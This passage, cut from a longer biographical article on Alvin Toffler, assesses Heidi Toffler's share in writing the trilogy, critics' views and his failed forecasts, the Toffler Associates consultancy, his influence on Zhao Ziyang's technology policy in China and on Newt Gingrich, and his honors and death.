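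The evidence of Heidi Toffler's work on the trilogy starts with the acknowledgments in *Future Shock*, where Alvin Toffler called her "an active intellectual partner" who had argued through the book with him point by point and edited every chapter. "It is, in large measure, her book as well as mine," he wrote. This is strong evidence because he wrote it before the book was famous and long before feminists pressed her to take a byline.

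Toffler dedicated *The Third Wave* to Heidi alone, and in the book he credited her with criticism, editing, and helping persuade him to write it. In the preface to *Powershift* he wrote that "The trilogy is as much hers as mine." He said her involvement had varied with her other commitments, but she had taken part at every stage, from travel and interviews through drafting to revision. Only his name was on *Powershift*, and the Los Angeles Times explained in 1990 that this was because he was the writer.

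Heidi Toffler's name first appeared on a cover with *War and Anti-War* in 1993. She told C-SPAN that *Future Shock* would have had less credibility in 1970 as a co-authored book. Alvin said he had disagreed then and still did. He also recalled that women at Fortune, with one exception, could only be researchers, which gives her view some support. But Betty Friedan, whose praise Bantam printed in the paperback, had already reached a mass audience under her own name.

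She also told the Times in 1993 that a byline had never meant much to her. She changed her mind after feminists called her a poor role model and men kept congratulating her on having a husband who gave her so much credit.

The couple described their method most fully on C-SPAN. They chose and outlined each book together, which could take years. Alvin then drafted a chapter and they reworked it together. "I do the keyboard stuff, but we do the thinking together," he said. Heidi corrected him during the interview on how he got the Fortune job and on whether the Chinese understood copyright, but she did not dispute this account. In 2006 he told the Times, "I write," and called her "the house critic," who understood how the ideas should be structured.

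Sources differ in how they credit Heidi Toffler. Encyclopedia.com's entry on Alvin, *Toffler, Alvin 1928-*, names her as co-author only from 1993, while its entry on her does so from *Future Shock* onward. Penguin Random House's *Heidi Toffler* credits her even with *The Culture Consumers*. Schneider called her a researcher and editor for the trilogy. Deborah Westphal, a former chief executive of the couple's consulting firm, wrote in Toffler Associates' *In Praise of Heidi Toffler* (2019) that the two had co-authored *Future Shock*.

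The evidence establishes that Heidi Toffler did research, edited the books and shared in the thinking behind them. Both partners' accounts suggest that Alvin wrote the first drafts, and no evidence establishes that she wrote any. Her contribution would make her a co-author in many academic fields, though a magazine might call her an unusually involved editor. Nearly all the evidence comes from the Tofflers themselves, so marked-up drafts would be a useful check, if any survive in the Toffler papers.

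### Reviews and failed forecasts

Many reviewers disliked Toffler's style. Richard Lingeman wrote in The New York Times that Toffler "sends flocks of facts and speculation whirling past like birds in a tornado." R. Z. Sheppard of Time complained of overheated prose that inflated "kernels of truth" into generalities. Anatole Broyard, reviewing *The Third Wave*, thought Toffler was often right but had "the hortatory tone we associate with being wrong." Langdon Winner found provocative observations in the book, especially on work and family, but felt that Toffler was too hurried to finish a thought.

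Toffler had anticipated some of this in the introduction to *The Third Wave*, where he wrote that he had to simplify because covering the same material in detail would take a whole library. On C-SPAN he complained that Americans assume a book that sells widely can't be serious.

Rosalind Williams made a more substantial objection in Technology Review, arguing that the high-technology industries Toffler admired would prolong the existing order: "New markets do not make a new civilization." Toffler held that families, values and culture were changing along with the technology. Even if they were, that would not show that the new industries were causing the change, or that it amounted to a new civilization.

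His record on specific forecasts is mixed. Schneider credited him with foreseeing cloning, personal computers, the internet and telecommuting. Some of these forecasts described work already under way, as with OLIVER, but he was good at spotting which work mattered. He was especially proud of his forecast of telecommuting. He recalled that The New York Times dismissed it on its front page in 1980, then reported there in 1994 that people were working at home.

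The failed predictions include cities under the sea, space colonies and paper clothing. The Los Angeles Times also listed his belief that the economy would never have another downturn. Toffler may have been overcorrecting, because as a young leftist he had expected a new depression after the war and the boom of the 1950s had proved him wrong.

In 2006, when Fisher asked Toffler about his mistakes, he answered that timing is the hardest thing to forecast. *Future Shock* had predicted the cloning of animals and humans by 1985, and he said that date came from a Nobel Prize–winning biologist who was too optimistic. He said people weren't wearing paper clothing "yet," and joked that futurists add that word to every failed forecast.

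Toffler made a more general defense in the introduction to *Future Shock*, where he wrote that "no serious futurist deals in 'predictions.'" He asked readers to put "probably" or "in my opinion" before every "will," and to focus more on the theme than the details. This defense is reasonable for a prediction like paper clothing. It is less helpful for the main thesis, because Toffler presented future shock as "a real sickness" that large numbers of people already had, and readers could ask for evidence of a claim about 1970.

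Later critics disputed this thesis. Shel Israel, writing for Forbes in 2012, objected to Toffler's picture of people isolated and depressed by a flood of messages, arguing that most people are wise enough to use the off button. The futures scholar Stuart Candy, quoted in NPR's obituary of Toffler on the GBH website, said the Tofflers were wrong to expect future shock to become a widespread social illness, though right to take acceleration seriously. The critic Ted Gioia went further, asserting in the subtitle of *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that the exact opposite happened.

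Toffler's replies were not entirely consistent. He told Fisher that the malaise had "absolutely" arrived and that research on stress supported him, although people did not describe themselves as sick of acceleration. In 2010 he suggested to NPR that younger generations might simply have adapted. If so, the limits on adaptation he described in 1970 were looser than he had thought. A contributor to *After Shock*, a collection of essays looking back at *Future Shock*, argued in Now and Next's *Future Shock @ 50* that the book may be more accurate now than when it came out. That is possible, but Toffler's thesis is hard to refute if it can always come true later. In 1970 he had also warned of "a massive adaptational breakdown" unless people quickly learned to control the rate of change. No country adopted the system of controls he proposed, and the breakdown has not happened.

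## Toffler Associates, readers in government, honors and death

Toffler had advised companies, including AT&T, as a sideline since the 1960s. In 1996, when he and Heidi Toffler were in their late sixties, they turned this work into a firm, Toffler Associates, founded with the business consultant Tom Johnson.

### The consulting firm

Deborah Westphal, chief executive of Toffler Associates from 2007 to 2018, wrote in the firm's *The Lifelong Learner* that the founders wanted to apply the ideas of the Third Wave and help clients cope with accelerating change. One early recruit was a former Air Force officer who, according to his biography on the National Academies website, had helped negotiate the START arms treaties and led teams that identified 43 new capabilities for the military. The firm therefore had good Pentagon connections from the beginning.

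Futurism was already a business by then. Time reported that a competitor, the Global Business Network, took in about $6 million a year by writing scenarios for companies. The magazine said the Tofflers, who had "made this market in the first place," now hoped to profit from it too through another venture, FutureNet.

Toffler explained part of the sales pitch in *Riding the Third Wave*, a joint interview with Johnson and Lawrence Bennigson (Toffler, Johnson and Bennigson, 1999). They argued that the biggest threats to successful companies would come from developments in culture, religion, politics and ethics that executives were not used to watching for.

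The firm's early clients are hard to identify. Westphal's author biography names Lockheed Martin, Microsoft, NASA, the National Security Agency and many others, but these are organizations she advised over a career of more than 30 years, and some may never have hired the firm. A brochure that Toffler Associates issued in 2025 lists work for the Federal Protective Service since 2014, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration since 2017, the Air Force Research Laboratory since 2019 and the Defense Logistics Agency since 2023. The firm also runs exercises for an unnamed national sports league, in which officials rehearse responding to a game-day emergency.

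Toffler Associates started in Manchester, Massachusetts, and still gave an address there in about 2008. It had moved to Reston, Virginia, near Washington, by the time it published a report for the fortieth anniversary of *Future Shock*. It later moved closer to Washington, to Arlington, where it announced in December 2018 that Maria Bothwell would succeed Westphal. In that announcement, Toffler Associates (2018) reported growth of 114 percent over three years.

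Toffler Associates was still in business in 2026, and its web page *We Deliver Future Proof® Solutions* reports more than 750 projects. In November 2025 Bothwell warned in the firm's *When the Future Becomes the Present* that the US government was losing its ability to look ahead. She cited an advocacy group's survey in which 73 percent of federal foresight units had lost funding, staff or influence, and 15 percent had closed. Her firm sells foresight to federal agencies, so she had a commercial interest in the subject.

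In the April 2026 Toffler Associates essay *From Obsolescence to Resilience*, Dave Baber applies Toffler's waves to the American defense industry. He argues that the industry was built for Second Wave volume and efficiency but now has to meet Third Wave demands for speed and adaptability, and he recommends combining the two approaches. Toffler used the waves to describe whole civilizations, including their families and politics. Baber uses them to describe two ways of organizing production, a narrower idea but an easier one to sell to procurement offices.

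### Zhao Ziyang and The Third Wave in China

The best evidence of Toffler's influence on a government comes from China. The historian Julian Gewirtz traced this influence in *The Futurists of Beijing* (Journal of Asian Studies, 2019), using Toffler's own papers and a collection of nearly 500 leaked documents related to Zhao Ziyang, who became premier in 1980 and ran the economic reforms day to day.

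*The Third Wave* reached China through Dong Leshan, a translator and researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. When he visited the United States in the spring of 1981, everyone he met was talking about the book. He summarized it in the magazine Dushu late that year, and a Chinese society for futures studies then invited Toffler to lecture. Toffler normally charged a large fee, but he was so eager to go that he offered to pay for the trip himself. He asked to meet political leaders and the people responsible for long-term planning.

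The Tofflers arrived at the end of December 1982, and Alvin spoke at the Academy on January 2. A conservative official, Hu Qiaomu, reportedly tried to keep the audience small because he thought Toffler was dismissive of socialism. Toffler recalled that his hosts kept asking whether China had to go through a traditional industrial revolution to feed its people. In March a Beijing publisher printed 3,000 copies of a translation for restricted circulation, with critical references to Marx removed.

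On October 9, 1983, Zhao told a conference of senior officials that a "New Technological Revolution" was coming and that China should plan for it over the next ten to twenty years. He cited Toffler by name for the view that developing countries could take "an entirely new route" to a Third Wave civilization without completing the Second. He also cited John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* and Japanese reporting on technology. Zhao set up two research groups to work out policies, one under the economist Ma Hong and the other under Wang Daohan, the mayor of Shanghai, who had met Toffler in January.

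Party conservatives saw Toffler's book as a rival to Marx's theory of history. On February 14, 1984, a central propaganda publication declared that the Third Wave was "not a scientific concept" and had no place in Party policy, and the authorities temporarily banned the book. Ma Hong criticized Toffler in public while continuing the work Zhao had assigned him. He said he was troubled by a graduate student at Peking University who had called Marxism out of date and Toffler's book "the most correct way of thinking." Toffler was delighted with what he was hearing from China, and a week after the attack he wrote to an American contact, "Our efforts have not been wasted."

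He turned out to be right. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved Ma's program that spring. The authorities lifted the restrictions on the book, and publishers printed as many as a million copies between 1983 and 1988. In a 1986 survey, 78.6 percent of college students said they had read it, though some probably said so only because it was fashionable.

Gewirtz connects this enthusiasm to the 863 Program, a state research program in fields such as biotechnology, computing and energy. In March 1986 four scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, proposing a national effort in high technology. Deng replied two days later that "Comrade Ziyang should take charge of this." Zhao Ziyang organized the program, and the leadership approved it that fall with a projected budget of ten billion renminbi. Official histories credit Deng, and many scholars had relied on an edited version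 of his note that left out Zhao's name.

The evidence that Toffler influenced Zhao's thinking about development is very strong, because Zhao said so to his own officials, who had to act on it. Toffler's connection to the 863 Program is less direct. By 1986 the "New Technological Revolution" had been official language for two years, and the four scientists also pointed to what rival countries were doing. Before Zhao's speech, Deng had already called for science to help quadruple China's output. China would probably have funded advanced research without Toffler, but he gave Zhao an argument that a poor country could start right away.

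Zhao adopted Toffler's ideas about technology but not his ideas about democracy. In *Future Shock*, Toffler had attacked top-down planning and wanted citizens to help choose technologies. In China, a team of 124 experts developed the program's first fifteen projects and the Party leadership approved them. When Zhao received the Tofflers on September 13, 1988, they asked him how freedom of expression was related to economic innovation. He answered, "Stability is necessary to make democratic advances." The following year he opposed martial law during the Tiananmen protests, lost his position and spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

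### Newt Gingrich, Steve Case and other admirers

Toffler's best-known American reader in government was Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in January 1995. Most of the evidence about their relationship comes from the two men themselves, whose accounts agree in outline. According to Mother Jones, Gingrich met the Tofflers in Chicago in the early 1970s, at a futurists' conference where they were the main speakers. He was then a young professor at West Georgia College. In a statement to Congress quoted in Enter Stage Right's *Gingrich, Toffler, and Gore*, Gingrich said he began working with them on anticipatory democracy in those years.

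The Tofflers promoted that idea through the Committee on Anticipatory Democracy. In 1975, at the request of congressional Democrats, they organized a conference on the subject for members of both houses. Toffler recalled inviting Gingrich as "probably the only Republican among the many futurists we knew," in a passage reprinted in *Third Way Contract* on the conservative website Enter Stage Right. He also said the conference led to the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, which kept members informed about long-range issues. Toffler's wider network of supporters "died on the vine," according to Kowincidence's *1976* (2009), a blog post about futurists in Washington.

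Gingrich may have been a futurist before he met Toffler. The study *Understanding Newt Gingrich* describes a memo he sent in his first year of teaching, 1970–71, to the committee choosing a new college president, with his thoughts on "the nature of our changing world." He could have been reading *Future Shock*, which came out in July 1970, but few new professors would have written such a memo unless the subject already interested them.

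As House Speaker, Newt Gingrich told the Ways and Means Committee to judge each proposal by whether it would help move the country into a Third Wave information society. He put *The Third Wave* at the top of his reading list for conservative legislators, urged members of Congress to read *Creating a New Civilization*, and wrote a foreword for its 1995 commercial edition.

This made the Tofflers a target for people who disliked Gingrich. Robert Borosage, of the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, argued in *What Gingrich Skipped in His Guru's Bible* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) that Toffler's views on minority power and globalism contradicted the conservative agenda. Conservatives were critical too. William Bennett, a former secretary of education, asked why futurists bothered to write books when they could play the market, John Judis reported in The New Republic.

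Borosage had a point about Gingrich's selective reading. The Tofflers were to Gingrich's left on some social issues, and they expected and accepted kinds of families that many of his voters opposed. Gingrich's friendship with them lasted more than twenty years, which suggests his praise was sincere. But while historians can trace Toffler's ideas in China from a speech to a research group and into policy, they can't similarly trace a law to Gingrich's reading list.

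Steve Case, a founder of the internet company AOL, also credited *The Third Wave* with shaping his thinking. He borrowed its title for his own book in 2016, although his waves are stages in the growth of the internet. Westphal wrote on the firm's website that forward-looking entrepreneurs in general "have Alvin Toffler to thank for the inspiration." Case's account is evidence only of Toffler's influence on him, and the firm has an interest in making the broader claim.

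Ted Turner said that Toffler's forecast of the decline of the three big television networks inspired him to start CNN. The channel went on the air in June 1980, less than three months after reviews of *The Third Wave* appeared, so if Turner's memory was right, he must have come across the idea earlier. Juan Atkins, a pioneer of techno music, credited the "techno-rebels" of *The Third Wave* with giving him the word "techno". That influence is small but unusually easy to believe, because the word survives as the genre's name.

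### Claims that rest on the Tofflers and their firm

The Tofflers said they had predicted the collapse of the Soviet Union, the fall of the Berlin Wall and the economic rise of Asia. Confirming such a claim requires a passage, published before the event, that states what would happen and roughly when. General remarks about the weakness of centralized industrial states would not be enough, since Toffler thought all such states were in trouble, including the United States. Until someone finds such a passage, the Soviet forecast is best treated as the couple's own account of their record.

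Westphal similarly claimed that Toffler's report eventually gave AT&T a head start on its breakup, but she offered no evidence from the company.

The firm's work for the military is better supported. In a testimonial that Toffler Associates published on its website, an Army office calls the firm's work "instrumental" to the first Army Installations Strategy, a plan for the service's bases. Firms choose their own testimonials, and even if this one is accurate, it only shows that the firm helped plan for bases. It does not establish that the Tofflers' theory of war changed how the United States fights.

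### Honors and rankings

The reference entry *Toffler, Alvin 1928-* lists Toffler's honors through 1984. The table adds two later ones.

| Year | Awarding body | Honor | What it recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | National Council for the Advancement of Educational Writing | Award | *The Schoolhouse in the City* |
| 1970 | McKinsey Foundation | Book Award | *Future Shock*, as a contribution to management literature |
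| 1970 | Playboy | Best article award | Magazine writing |
| 1972 | Jury of the Prix du Meilleur Livre Étranger, France | Prize for best foreign book | *Future Shock* |
| 1972 | University of Western Ontario, University of Cincinnati, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Miami University | Honorary doctorates | Career |
| 1975 | Ripon College | Honorary doctorate | Career |
| 1983 | American Society of Journalists and Authors | Author of the Year | Writing |
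| 1984 | French government | Officier de l'Ordre des Arts et des Lettres | Contribution to arts and letters |
| 1984 | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Fellowship | Career |
| 1984 | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Centennial Award | Career |
| 1984 | Manhattan College | Honorary doctorate | Career |
| 2005 | American Society of Journalists and Authors | Career award | Career |
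| 2006 | Brown University | Independent Award, shared with Heidi Toffler | Joint work |

*Future Shock* won the only two major book prizes on the list, and four of the six honorary doctorates came within two years of its publication. The honors from scientists and engineers came after *The Third Wave*. Heidi Toffler shared only the last award, although her husband had said in print since 1970 that the work was largely hers too.

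In 2002 the consulting company Accenture listed Toffler among the top 50 "business intellectuals," along with Bill Gates and the management writer Peter Drucker. In 2006 the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, named him one of 50 foreigners who had shaped modern China. The newspaper was hardly neutral, since it had hosted the Tofflers in 1988, but Gewirtz's research supports its choice.

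### Death and obituaries

Toffler died in his sleep at his home in the Bel-Air section of Los Angeles on June 27, 2016, at the age of 87. Obituaries gave no cause of death. Heidi Toffler survived him by less than three years. Their only child, Karen, had died in 2000 at 46 after a long illness.

The Los Angeles Times remembered him as the man who became a household name by describing a nation bewildered by change. It credited him with foreseeing wider use of renewable energy, the move away from the traditional nuclear family and an information age built on computers. It also noted that he had expected small enterprises to flourish and governments to lose control of information, but died in a time of giant technology companies and internet censorship. China kept its censors even though its leaders had read him more carefully than most.

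Obituary writers had to decide whether to judge Toffler as a forecaster. He said that he wanted to clarify the present and push people to "think outside the conventional frame." Ten years before the obituaries, Lawrence Fisher had similarly described him in strategy+business as "less a reliable prophet than a brilliant synthesist."

In her tribute for the firm, Westphal wrote that the people behind the books, more than the books themselves, had changed how governments and businesses thought about the future. She knew Toffler well, and he was evidently persuasive in person. But Zhao Ziyang, his most powerful reader, was citing *The Third Wave* to his officials almost five years before he met Toffler.
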